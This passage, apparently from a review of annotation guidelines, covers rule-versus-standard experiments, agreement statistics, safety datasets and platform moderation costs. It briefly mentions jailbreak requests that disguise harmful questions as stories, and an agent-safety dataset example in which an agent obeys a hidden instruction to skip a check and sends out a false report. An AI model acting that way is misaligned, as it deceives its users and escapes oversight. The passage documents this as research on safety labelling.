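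Both annotators with criteria said it was still unclear whether some tweets were aimed at others. One explained that a tweet often has several sentences, which made it possible to argue for either answer. The two agreed on about 91% of tweets for this question, and on about 91% for the level of aggression. Kappa was 0.84 for aggression but 0.59 for the target, because one answer to the target question was much more common than the other.

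### Rules, standards and bonuses

Laux and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, and measured accuracy and time per item. The task, however, was about wheelchair access. They recruited 307 people through the online platform Prolific and asked each to sort 100 photographs of building entrances into barrier-free and not barrier-free. Chance decided which of three sets of instructions each person saw:

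- The standard was a single sentence, which required that wheelchair users could get in without another person's help.
- The rules were three short points, about 70 words in all. An entrance must have no steps, although a doorstep or curb of up to two centimetres is acceptable. Ramps must be easy to use and safe, and must have a handrail.
- The incomplete rules left out the two-centimetre limit and the handrail.

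Accuracy was 85.6% under the rules, 76.8% under the incomplete rules and 74.9% under the standard. People took 2.95 seconds per image with the rules and 2.56 seconds with the standard. They took about as long with the incomplete rules as with the full ones, so they spent the extra time checking conditions but were only two percentage points more accurate than with the standard. A company that writes incomplete rules may therefore slow down labelling for little gain in accuracy.

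One of the researchers made the answer key by applying the full rules to the photographs. A person working under the standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a short ramp with no handrail, and that answer would count as wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people are more likely to give the answer a rule requires when they have read the rule, but not that the rules are better at identifying which buildings wheelchair users can enter.

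Laux and colleagues reply that they based the rules on German building codes, and that people who had the rules still made mistakes. Although the three points stayed on the screen throughout, these people got about one image in seven wrong, mostly images of entrances that did have a barrier. Accuracy on those entrances was 60% under the standard and 76% under the rules, while accuracy on barrier-free entrances was between 86% and 95% in every group. The rules mainly helped people notice disqualifying details, though people still often missed them.

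Half of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Average accuracy was 80.1% among participants offered the bonus and 78.2% among the rest.

| Change | Gain in accuracy | Extra time per image | Extra time per additional correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules instead of a standard | 10.7 points | 0.39 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
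| A bonus instead of none | 1.9 points | 0.67 seconds | 35 seconds |

The rules were far better value than the bonus, even before counting the bonus payments. If everyone had earned the £3, each additional correct label would have cost about £1.58 in bonuses. The comparison leaves out the cost of writing the rules, but a company pays that only once, while it pays bonuses for as long as the work continues. Laux and colleagues point out that a smaller bonus might have worked just as well.

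Within the three groups, the bonus made a statistically significant difference only to people who had the full rules, whose accuracy reached 86.7% with it. This makes sense, because people can't apply a handrail requirement that their instructions don't mention, however hard they try. When a company pays annotators for matching an answer key, vague instructions reduce their earnings as well as their accuracy. A person who is right on 75% of images, roughly the average under the standard, would pass the eight-out-of-ten test only about 53% of the time, compared with about 84% for someone with the average accuracy under the rules.

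People also preferred the rules. 56% of those given the rules said the instructions had helped a lot, compared with 43% of those given the standard and 40% of those given the incomplete rules. People given the rules reported trouble with 14 images on average, compared with 18 for those given the standard. Everyone became faster with practice, and the people with rules began to catch up, but those with the standard remained faster to the end.

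### Longer text and example pictures

Making a guideline longer does not always make it more useful. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested three versions of the instructions for outlining surgical instruments in video frames of keyhole surgery. The shortest version had 168 words. The second had 446 words, with more detailed definitions, counterexamples and some uncommon cases. The third had 961 words and added pictures and additional rare cases. Each of the 864 annotators used only one version. Four labelling companies employed 156 of them, and the rest worked on Mechanical Turk. They produced 14,040 annotated images.

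The main measure was the number of severe errors, in which an annotator's outline had no overlap with a real instrument. Lengthening the instructions from 168 to 446 words made no significant difference. The median change across the four companies and Mechanical Turk was a 0.4% increase, and individual results ranged from 32% fewer errors to 15% more. The version with pictures reduced severe errors at all five by 14% to 52% compared with the 446-word text. Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as dark ones or those where instruments crossed.

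The same team surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work and expected comprehensive text and pictures to improve their labels. In this task, pictures did help, but the added text alone did not.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of pictures, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the second version and covered some cases that the second left out. Annotators were also not randomly assigned to versions. The companies worked through the three versions in order, with new annotators and a gap of at least ten days each time. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every clarification helps annotators. They fit better with the earlier prediction that added text helps only if it settles questions that annotators actually face.

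It is unclear how far this applies to harmful content. An instrument has a visible edge that a picture can show. The nearest equivalent in a hate speech guideline is a worked example of a borderline post, which shows how to treat one kind of irony or quotation but may not help with others. Example images in a guideline on violence or sexual exploitation would also add to the distressing material annotators have to see.

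In a follow-up experiment, *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company would do better to spend its money on checking. They used the same three versions of the instructions and studied the internal checks at the four labelling companies, where 34 experienced reviewers could correct every outline before delivery. With the two longer versions, these checks made no difference to the median accuracy of the outlines at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the others. Better instructions improved quality much more. The checks may have helped so little partly because the reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, and a reviewer who has read the same unclear passage has no particular reason to correct an annotator's reading of it.

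The choice of workforce also affected cost and quality. For the same images, the companies charged 25% to 82% of what the work cost on Mechanical Turk. About a fifth of the Mechanical Turk images were spam, which people had submitted to collect the payment without doing the task, while the companies delivered no spam. The workers were outlining instruments, and the follow-up did not test how well company staff and crowd workers apply a moderation policy.

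### Many categories and little time

In the Google paper *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues write that policy manuals for reviewing online video typically contain hundreds of fine-grained policies. Reviewers have limited time for each video and struggle to recall all the policies for every part they watch, which the paper calls information overload.

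Deodhar and colleagues at Google kept the policies as they were and changed the reviewers' screen. They trained models to predict which parts of a video broke which policy, and showed the predictions as hints. In the first design, line graphs under the video showed the scores for seven policies. In the second, which covered 18 policies, the software marked suspicious segments with the name of the policy, and reviewers accepted or rejected each one. The team measured quality by comparing ordinary reviewers' final decisions with those of more experienced colleagues who had more time for each video.

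With the graphs, reviewers spent 14% less time on violating videos longer than ten minutes, and 20% less on those longer than half an hour. Reviews took 3% longer with the second design than with the first, but reviewers marked 24% more segments per video. Both designs also improved reviewers' decisions. For violence, the team increased the number of policies with hints from two to nine, and the share of violating videos that reviewers caught rose by 35% compared with the first design.

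These results fit the theory that people forget some categories when the list is long. But the hints also told reviewers where to look, which would have helped even someone who had memorised every policy. To test the effect of the number of categories directly, a team would have to give some reviewers a shorter list and leave everything else unchanged. Reviewers accepted only 35% of the suggested segments, so they were not approving whatever the software proposed. Deodhar and colleagues still warn that people may come to rely on the hints and overlook violations the software has not flagged.

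People who rely on the same hints can also agree for the wrong reason. In *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023), 11 volunteers judged whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Some saw only the caption, while others also saw a short explanation from ChatGPT, which picked out telling words, such as a brand name or a discount code, and gave reasons why the post might or might not be an advertisement. Four people labelled the posts both with and without the explanations. The researchers report that the explanations consistently increased agreement and accuracy, and that the volunteers felt more confident.

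The increase in accuracy is encouraging, but the increase in agreement is hard to interpret. Suppose two annotators agree on 75% of posts when they work alone. If both accept the software's suggestions on the same half of the posts and judge the rest for themselves, they will agree on 87.5%, even if neither understands the policy any better. Any bias in the suggestions also passes into the labels. Bertaglia and colleagues told ChatGPT to lean towards "sponsored" in uncertain cases, because they wanted to find undisclosed advertisements. Annotators who followed its suggestions would tend to make the same mistakes on the same posts, which would raise their agreement score.

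### Judgements that the instructions did not ask for

Annotators also consider things that their instructions leave out. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Each person rated about 50 images and could add comments. From the 5,372 comments, the researchers concluded that guidelines influence both which images people flag and how they justify their choices. But everyone had the same instructions, so the study can't show what effect different instructions would have had.

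It is more useful as a record of what influences annotators besides the guideline. Annotators were asked to concentrate on the image, but many judged the prompt as well, and some objected to a racist prompt that had produced a harmless picture. The instructions did not mention image quality, yet annotators described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Nudity seemed to distract some people from stereotypes or violence in the same image. A guideline could address each of these problems, for instance by telling annotators to ignore rendering faults, but its author would first have to know about them, and inviting open comments in a pilot is a cheap way to find out.

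Wang and colleagues compared two questions by asking every annotator how harmful they personally found each image and how harmful other people would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women averaged 0.98 and 1.21. White annotators raised their scores by 0.34 when they thought of others, and Black annotators by 0.14. If annotators are asked only whether an image is "harmful", they have to decide whose reaction counts, and those who imagine other people's reactions will probably give higher scores than those who report their own.

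### Which kinds of complexity these experiments tested

Of the four kinds of complexity described earlier, specific criteria have the most support from the experiments. Röttger and colleagues found that a detailed guideline greatly increased agreement on disputed posts, and Laux and colleagues found that rules increased accuracy on a task with agreed correct answers. Hou's results are similar but provide weaker evidence, because the two pairs of annotators had different training. All three studies compared a fairly clear guideline with very little guidance, so they give little indication of whether adding many more clauses would help a platform that already has a long guideline.

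The evidence on length is weaker. Rädsch and colleagues varied the number of words, but each longer version also had different content. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guideline was both longer and more specific than the definition they compared it with. Deodhar and colleagues varied how many categories came with hints but kept the full list the same, so their results are at most indirect evidence about the number of categories. None of these researchers revised a guideline partway through to see how long people kept applying the old text.

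The guidelines were also much shorter than a large platform's. At 250 words a minute, the longest version in the surgical experiment takes about four minutes to read, while a 30,000-word policy takes two hours. Laux and colleagues' participants spent less than five minutes on average labelling all their images, with the instructions in view. Moderators work from manuals too long to keep on screen, so they rely much more on memory.

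A short experiment could underestimate or overestimate the value of a complicated rule in that work. With months of practice, people might learn the rule so well that they became more accurate with almost no extra time. They might instead forget rare clauses, take shortcuts or confuse the current version with an earlier one, and lose much of the gain in accuracy. Tiredness and distress could also build up over months, which an afternoon's work would not reveal.

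A platform could investigate this by randomly assigning its own recruits to the full guideline or a shorter version, mixing the same hidden test items into everyone's work each month, and recording accuracy, speed and how many people leave. Experts would have to label the test items by the full policy, since that is what the platform enforces. This would favour the full guideline on any item that depended on a clause missing from the short one, as happened with the handrail rule in Laux and colleagues' experiment. The platform should therefore report those items separately from those that both versions cover.

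## What published safety datasets record about effort and agreement

Most of the experiments described so far took each person a day or less. Teams that build safety datasets work for much longer, and they often publish how many people took part, what they earned and how well they agreed. Nobody randomly assigned these teams different guidelines, so their records are poor evidence of what causes agreement, but they are better evidence of how much effort labelling takes and how much agreement a careful team can expect.

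### A day of Twitter

The largest such project in hate speech research is an audit of Twitter by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They examined how consistently the company enforced its policy on hateful conduct before Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. They drew 540,000 tweets from everything that users posted publicly over 24 hours in September 2022, taking 45,000 in each of eight languages and 45,000 from each of four countries where English was the main language on the platform. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

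The team recruited 36 experienced annotators who were native or near-native speakers, three for each language or country. Each annotator labelled all 45,000 tweets in their trio's sample, which produced 1.6 million labels. They chose between "hateful", "offensive" and "neutral". The definition of "hateful" followed Twitter's policy, and "offensive" meant abuse or profanity that targeted no protected group, which the policy allowed.

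Annotators earned between $5 and $24 an hour, depending on their country, education and experience. At 100 tweets an hour, the speed that Tonneau and colleagues assume for platform moderators, each annotator would have needed 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work. The whole team would have needed 16,200 hours and earned between $81,000 and $389,000 in total.

An annotator who sees thousands of harmless tweets in a row can easily start marking everything neutral. To catch this, the researchers hid four clear violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets, two of them hateful and two from other categories such as scams. Anyone who missed one had to redo the whole batch. The test is strict because a person who recognises 90% of clear violations would fail it on about a third of batches, and each repeat would take 25 hours at the speed above. However, it only detects missed violations, so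 someone who flagged far too many tweets would pass.

Even with this much care, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.50 overall, and it ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Agreement also varied among the five trios that applied the same policy to mostly English tweets. Kappa was 0.64 for tweets from the United States, 0.63 for India, 0.53 for Nigeria and 0.51 for Kenya, but 0.42 for the general English sample. That sample mixed tweets from around the world, which may have made local insults harder to recognise. Each score also depends on just three people, so a different trio might have produced a quite different result.

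Annotators also checked more than half of the tweets for scams and adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams across the eight languages. Scams were much rarer, which lowers kappa, but rarity can't fully explain the difference. The random samples from India and Kenya contained almost the same number of scams, 66 and 63, yet kappa was 0.62 in one country and 0.30 in the other. Tonneau and colleagues think scams are also harder to label consistently. A tweet often doesn't contain the facts needed to tell whether an offer is fraudulent.

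The published labels are probably more consistent than these scores suggest. When all three annotators chose different categories, they discussed the tweet. The study's lead author also reviewed every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful and corrected the label where necessary. The final set of hateful tweets therefore reflects one person's reading of the policy across eight languages. This review did not cover hateful tweets that all three annotators missed.

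The 0.29% rate of hate speech used in the earlier cost examples comes from this audit. Its random samples in the eight languages contained 240,000 tweets, of which 706 were hateful, so the team collected about 1,020 labels for each hateful tweet. The figure was about 500 in French and 2,800 in Portuguese. Only 60 tweets called for violence or made direct threats, or one for every 12,000 labels. Random samples could hardly supply enough examples to train a classifier on violent hate speech.

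### What human review would cost a platform

Tonneau and colleagues also used their labels to estimate what it would cost Twitter to have people review enough tweets to prevent 80% of users' engagement with hateful tweets. In their simulation, a classifier scores every tweet for hatefulness, and the software ranks the tweets by combining this score with the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Moderators then review the tweets in order, starting from the top.

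The main estimate assumes that three moderators review each tweet, each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour, and they work eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Moderators of English tweets earn $20 an hour, and the others earn the equivalent in local purchasing power, such as $4.53 for Arabic. The costs are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Scenario, for all eight languages | Moderators on duty each day | Share of revenue |
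|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| One reviewer per tweet, 100 tweets an hour | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| One reviewer per tweet, 200 tweets an hour | 3,611 | 1.3% |
| Three reviewers, 100 tweets an hour, finding 80% of all hateful tweets | 26,654 | 16.6% |

The last scenario costs twice as much as the first because most hateful tweets reach almost nobody. Two-thirds of them attracted no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement. A platform that only wants to limit exposure can leave most of the others unreviewed.

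The researchers assumed three reviewers because their own annotators had agreed only moderately. This changes the earlier conclusion that a clearer guideline saves little on reviewing, which assumed two reviewers and a tie-breaker whatever the level of agreement. If a clearer guideline let the company trust one reviewer instead of three, it would save two-thirds of the cost. Even with the existing guideline, a platform doesn't need three reviews of every tweet. Using two reviewers, and a third only for the 20% of tweets on which they disagreed, would reduce the cost from 7.9% of revenue to about 5.8%.

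The estimate depends just as heavily on low wages. Much of the work is in languages such as Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers perform worst and the assumed pay is lowest, so the simulated work pays an average of only about $6.30 an hour. If every moderator earned $20 an hour, the same work would cost about $1.27 billion, a quarter of Twitter's revenue.

Tonneau and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound on the effort required, since platforms rarely pay for three reviews. But it covers only wages, not training, management or equipment. It also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review and remove it before more people see it. Trained annotators often disagreed about such tweets, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

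Reaching the 80% target for English tweets alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. The researchers conclude that hate speech persists mainly because of how platforms spend their money, not because reviewing it is technically impossible. The figures for English and German support this conclusion fairly well. The evidence is weaker for all eight languages together, because the cost would be 7.9% of revenue and the gap between that and the 10% fine is within the margin of error.

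### Smaller teams and more detailed labels

Most safety datasets are far smaller than the Twitter audit, and students often do the labelling. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) describes the TRuST dataset, which combines examples from five older collections of toxic and harmless text. Six undergraduates, paid $10 an hour, labelled 11,498 of these examples after three rounds of training. They chose the group a text was about from 24 options (including "no target"), judged whether the text was toxic, and marked the words that made it so. Only three of the six were still available for the last task.

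Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked six students to label difficult requests to AI chatbots as part of their coursework. For each request, the students wrote a sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, then rated its harmfulness on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. All six first labelled the same 30 requests, and the team finished the guideline only after this pilot. The median time per request was 57 seconds. The dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 requests.

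Labelling takes much longer when the item is a record of an AI agent using software tools to carry out a user's instructions. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 such records for *ATBench*, each with about nine turns and 4,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 12 minutes to read one. Two reviewers checked every record, so the reading alone would have taken about 400 hours. For each unsafe record, the labels identify where the risk came from (8 categories), how the agent failed (14 categories) and what harm resulted (10 categories).

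Haber and colleagues published another dataset in 2023, which the survey *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of thorough documentation. They hired 14 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to decide whether 15,000 social media comments from Singapore contained an attack on someone. They screened and trained the annotators, gave them an extensive guideline, and told them to apply it regardless of their own beliefs.

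| Dataset | What annotators decided | Annotators | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit (2026) | Hateful, offensive or neutral | 36 native or near-native speakers, $5 to $24 an hour | Screening and briefing, then hidden tests in every batch | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 |
| TRuST (2025) | Toxic or not; target group; toxic words | 6 undergraduates, $10 an hour (3 for toxic words) | Three rounds of training | Krippendorff's alpha 0.56; 0.66; 0.55 |
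| AIMS (2026) | Safe or harmful, from a four-point scale | 6 students, as coursework | 30 shared requests | Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
| ATBench (2026) | Source of risk; type of failure; harm | 3 graduate students who research agent safety | Full definitions and labelling rules | 84.7%; 67.3%; 84.7% match with final labels |
| Singapore comments (2023) | Attack or not | 14 freelancers | Screening and training | Fleiss' kappa 0.31 |

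Older datasets have similar scores. Atil and colleagues list toxicity alphas of 0.51 for Social Bias Frames (2020), 0.46 for HateXplain (2021) and 0.64 for ToxiGen (2022). Most of these kappas and alphas are "moderate" on the 1977 scale.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Agreement scores can be misleading when used to rank annotators, so the table does not establish that the TRuST students did best or that Haber and colleagues' freelancers did worst. Even comparing two scores from the same team can be misleading. The TRuST students had an alpha of 0.66 for target groups and 0.56 for toxicity, although the first task had 24 options and the second only two.

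The share of each label in the finished dataset allows a rough estimate of how often the students gave the same answer. About half of the texts were toxic, so chance agreement was about 50%, and an alpha of 0.56 means the students gave the same answer about 78% of the time. For target groups, chance agreement was only about 16%, so an alpha of 0.66 corresponds to about 71%. As in the earlier example of splitting labels, alpha was higher for target groups even though the students probably gave the same answer less often.

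The third TRuST score measures how closely students agreed on which words were toxic. Atil and colleagues gave partial credit when, for example, one student marked two words and another marked only one of them. Their formula treats one selection contained within another as a closer match than two selections that only partly overlap. A stricter formula would have produced a lower score from the same labels.

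The percentages for ATBench measure how often three people matched the dataset's final labels on 50 records, not how often they agreed with each other. They are not corrected for chance. Two people who each match the final label for the type of failure 67% of the time could agree with each other on as few as 35% of records.

The choice of items affects agreement scores at least as much as the choice of statistic. Ferrao and colleagues selected requests that a classifier found hard to judge and reached a kappa of 0.55, while the Twitter audit used mostly ordinary tweets and reached 0.50. We can't infer from these scores which team was more careful. The students who labelled AIMS could also mark a request for removal if it was nonsensical or too ambiguous, and the team discarded 11% of annotations, mostly for this reason. Discarding the hardest items usually raises agreement on the rest.

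Haber and colleagues trained their annotators and documented their methods unusually well, but all three annotators agreed on only 49% of comments, which suggests that agreement is an unreliable measure of professionalism. If each had tossed a coin, all three would have agreed on 25%. The same annotators all agreed on the language of 70% of the comments, so the difficulty seems to have been largely in deciding what counts as an attack.

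Comparisons within a project are safer, because the people and items stay the same. In ATBench, annotators matched the final label much less often for the type of failure than for the harm or the source of the risk. Failure type had the most categories, and Li and colleagues also point out that they are closer in meaning. For example, if an agent obeys a hidden instruction to skip a check and then sends out a false report, it has acted without confirmation, trusted a tool too readily and passed on unverified information. Under the guideline, annotators choose the failure most central to the chain of events, which is a standard rather than a rule in the terms used earlier.

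### Labelling the same items twice

The requests in AIMS came from WildGuardMix, a 2024 dataset that developers use to train safety classifiers. The students labelled them without seeing their existing labels. Ferrao and colleagues found that the two sets of labels differed for 27.5% of requests. The students judged 15.2% of all requests harmful when the original label was safe, and the reverse was true for 12.3%.

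Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of requests written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, for instance by disguising a harmful question as part of a story, compared with 7.0% of other requests. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that automated labelling missed the harm in disguised requests more often than people did.

The study changed more than a quarter of the labels it rechecked, but it rechecked only requests that were hard to classify, so that rate doesn't apply to all of WildGuardMix. To find these requests, the team trained three classifiers on a tenth of the dataset, applied them to the rest, and kept the requests to which they gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. If 5% of a dataset's requests were this difficult, relabelling them at the same rate would change about 1.4% of all its labels. The remaining labels might contain mistakes too, but this study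 didn't look for them.

Not every change corrects a mistake. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two students disagreed with each other on about 22% of requests. The students disagreed with the original labels only slightly more often. A third group of annotators would probably have produced yet another set of labels for many of these requests.

The researchers tested whether the new labels were more useful by training the same model on the same requests with each set of labels. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 rose from 0.800 with the original labels to 0.811 with the students' labels, and to 0.822 when the training data also included the students' descriptions of what users wanted. Replacing more than a quarter of the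 labels made only a small difference. One likely reason is that the changes went in both directions, so the original labels had not taught the model to be consistently too strict or too lenient.

Disputed labels may do more harm in a test set. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the students would score only 72.5% on these requests if graded against the original labels. A difference of a few points between two classifiers on hard cases like these may come from whose labels are used to grade them.

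Checking existing labels is quicker than labelling from scratch, but the two methods can produce different estimates of label quality. The software that generated ATBench's records also labelled them, and five of the researchers then audited all 1,000. They changed the overall safe or unsafe verdict on only five records, but made 165 changes to the more detailed labels on 129 of the 497 unsafe records. Separately, three graduate students chose their own labels for 50 unsafe records.

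| Label | Changed by auditors | Students chose a different label from the final one |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| Type of failure | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Harm | 6.8% | 15.3% |

When labelling the type of failure, the students disagreed with the final label more than twice as often as the auditors had changed the original one. The students' sample was small, but the auditors also had a different task. They were checking whether the record supported the existing label, so they had no reason to change it when other labels were also defensible. A company that shows its reviewers the first annotator's answer should expect the same effect. In that case, a low correction rate means that most labels are defensible, but not that other people would have chosen them.

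Some datasets need relabelling because nobody judged the individual items. A language model generated the texts in ToxiGen, and the dataset's creators labelled each text by the prompt that produced it, assuming that a toxic prompt leads to a toxic text. Atil and colleagues found these labels more unreliable than those in the four other collections they drew on.

### What researchers disclose

Comparisons like these are possible only when researchers publish the details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main language technology conferences and one journal in the field. They used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks, after testing it against 72 tasks that people had coded by hand. The tasks covered all kinds of language research, and only a small part concerned hate speech and similar subjects.

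| Detail disclosed | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the work | 20% | 40% |
| Any training of annotators | 13% | 21% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 38% | 63% |
| Specific rate or amount of pay | 18% | 32% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |

Disclosure has clearly improved, but in the later period researchers still gave no pay figure for two-thirds of tasks and no measure of agreement for more than half. Some of the missing agreement figures are legitimate, because agreement can't be calculated when only one person labels each item and means little when people write free text. Researchers described their methods more fully when building a dataset than when asking people to judge a model's output. Those working on hate speech, bias and other socially sensitive subjects documented their work no better overall than anyone else, although annotators'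 backgrounds matter more in those subjects.

In 2022 the field's main professional body introduced a checklist that asks authors about their annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that disclosure had been rising since 2018 and rose more slowly after the checklist appeared, with no clear jump. They suggest the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

The true rates of disclosure are probably lower than the table suggests, because the survey selected papers that mentioned human annotation in the title or abstract. The figures also differ in reliability. When two members of the team independently coded the same tasks, alpha was 0.74 for whether annotators were paid but only 0.33 for whether the guidelines were available. The coders could check whether a paper reported pay, but they had to judge whether somebody could repeat the work from the published guidelines.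 The theory of rules and standards predicts this difference, which appeared even though the coders were academics who had helped to write the definitions. Coding and adjudicating the 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task.

Published agreement scores may overstate typical agreement, because a team whose annotators barely agreed has an obvious reason to leave the score out. Comparing many projects might show whether better-trained annotators agree more, but researchers mention training for only about one task in five. For the rest, a reader can't tell whether there was no training or the researchers didn't describe it.

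## What platforms disclose about their labelling operations

Large platforms label far more content than the research teams described above, and often publish less about how they do it. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day, some of them now with AI models, so it labels more items in three days than the Twitter audit covered. The available figures come mainly from papers by the companies' own engineers and from transparency reports required by European Union law.

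### TikTok's manual workflow

Chen and colleagues write that TikTok often updates its guidelines monthly and has to retrain annotators each time before it can collect new labels. Annotators spend 35 to 80 seconds on a video. When only one person labels each video, as with clear-cut issues such as clickbait, quality assurance staff re-check a random sample.

The delay caused by retraining is probably a bigger burden than the wages. If each revision required two hours of retraining, as in the invented project above, it would take little more than 1% of a full-time annotator's month. But the company can't collect labels under the new rule until annotators have learned it, and any classifier it trains in the meantime will reflect the old rule.

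Chen and colleagues put the cost of manual annotation at tens of millions of dollars a month, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Even if people labelled all 200,000 videos a day and spent 80 seconds on each, the work would take about 134,000 hours a month. At $15 an hour, that would cost $2 million, or $6 million if every video were reviewed three times. The larger sum may include management, checking and offices, or videos beyond the 200,000, but they give no breakdown. It indicates the size of the operation, but dividing it by the number of videos would not give a reliable cost per label.

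The labels are also less accurate than this expense might suggest. On sexually suggestive content, manual labels had an F1 score of 0.73. If annotators missed violating videos as often as they flagged acceptable ones, they missed 27% of the violating videos, and 27% of the videos they flagged were acceptable. Chen and colleagues blame low accuracy on annotators' limited education and experience. An unclear guideline could produce the same score, and they don't publish figures on how often annotators agreed, which would help distinguish the two causes.

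The "inverted V" item mentioned earlier shows how a precise rule can still be hard to apply. Annotators decide only whether a particular area between or below the breasts is visible, not whether the video is sexual. But they still have to recognise the shape, which may occupy a small part of a single frame, and the definition doesn't specify how much of it must show or for how long. In one of the engineers' examples, a breast is briefly visible in a blurry, chaotic nightclub scene.

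The expanded definition the engineers wrote for their model may remove some of that doubt, but it takes about four minutes to read, at least three times as long as an annotator spends on a video. Annotators would have to memorise the definition, whereas the model can look it up. The engineers don't report how often people get this item wrong.

### Expert labels at Meta

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who work at Meta, describe a labelling process there in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Policy makers label a few hundred representative examples to set the standard, then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of these need several rounds of feedback and correction, and each round adds several weeks.

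It is unclear whether one reviewer or a team produces the "a few hundred" labels. If one full-time reviewer produces 300 a week, each label takes eight minutes, at least six times as long as a TikTok annotator spends on a video. If a team of ten produces them, each label takes 80 minutes of reviewer time.

Liu and colleagues estimate that going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. A team that needs 3,000 labels might spend two months on training, ten weeks on labelling at 300 a week and three weeks on corrections, which is about five months in total. If the company revised its guideline every month, as TikTok often does, the guideline would change four or five times before the team finished the dataset.

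The tenfold rise in cost is more surprising. The number of labels also rises tenfold, from 300 to 3,000, so the cost per label would stay the same or go up. Under the formula given earlier, it should fall because the team writes the guideline only once. Training more reviewers and correcting their work may cancel that saving, at least for datasets of this size.

Liu and colleagues give these figures as background when arguing for a training method that needs far fewer labels, and they publish no records to support them. Chen and colleagues were also presenting a system meant to replace much of their annotators' work. Both groups had a reason to emphasise how slow and expensive manual labelling is, although their estimates may still be right.

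### Pinterest's hierarchy and golden set

Tian and colleagues explain that Pinterest trusts different grades of labeller to different degrees. Policy experts write the policy and have the final say on what it means. Highly trained specialists label the golden set and settle disagreements about it. Large teams of non-experts and AI models do the everyday labelling, and lead reviewers oversee its quality. The company calls this arrangement the "Pyramid of Truth", in which labels from the top are the most trustworthy but also expensive and scarce.

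Pinterest chooses what its specialists label to make good use of their time. Candidates for the golden set come from users' reports and from samples taken to measure prevalence. A model estimates how closely each candidate's image resembles those already in the set, and specialists receive mostly the unfamiliar ones. The team also sorts images into 256 visual groups and counts how many the set covers. This helps find new kinds of picture, but a caption can make an innocent picture a violation, and a measure based on images alone would not show that such cases were missing.

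Pinterest treats a low kappa as a sign of an unclear policy or poor training, and a shared misreading as a reason to retrain everyone. But kappa can also be low because violations are rare, so a company that calculated it on ordinary content might rewrite a policy that was already clear. Pinterest's golden set for adult content mostly avoids this problem because it contains roughly equal numbers of violating and acceptable items.

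Tian and colleagues publish their results only as differences from the performance of a single non-expert reviewer. One AI model caught 22.6 percentage points more of the violating items than that reviewer did. Since no labeller can catch more than 100%, the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of them.

Taking the majority view of three non-experts raised the share of violations caught by only 4.0 points. If each had caught 77% and made mistakes independently, the majority would have caught about 87%. The smaller gain suggests that reviewers often missed the same items. The same gain would also be possible if three independent reviewers each caught only 58%, which would be worse. If reviewers did miss the same items, retraining would be the remedy under Pinterest's own diagnosis, and paying two more people to vote on each item would be a poor use of money.

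### Staff and training in the EU reports

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, these platforms must report every six months on the accuracy of their automated systems and on their moderators' qualifications and languages. The Commission introduced standard templates in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports based on them in February 2026.

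Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, lists reviewers for Facebook and Instagram together. It also gives the share of automated actions on ordinary Facebook posts that Meta later reversed, a rough indicator of error.

| Language | Reviewers | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 16.5% |
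| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| French | 606 | 15.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

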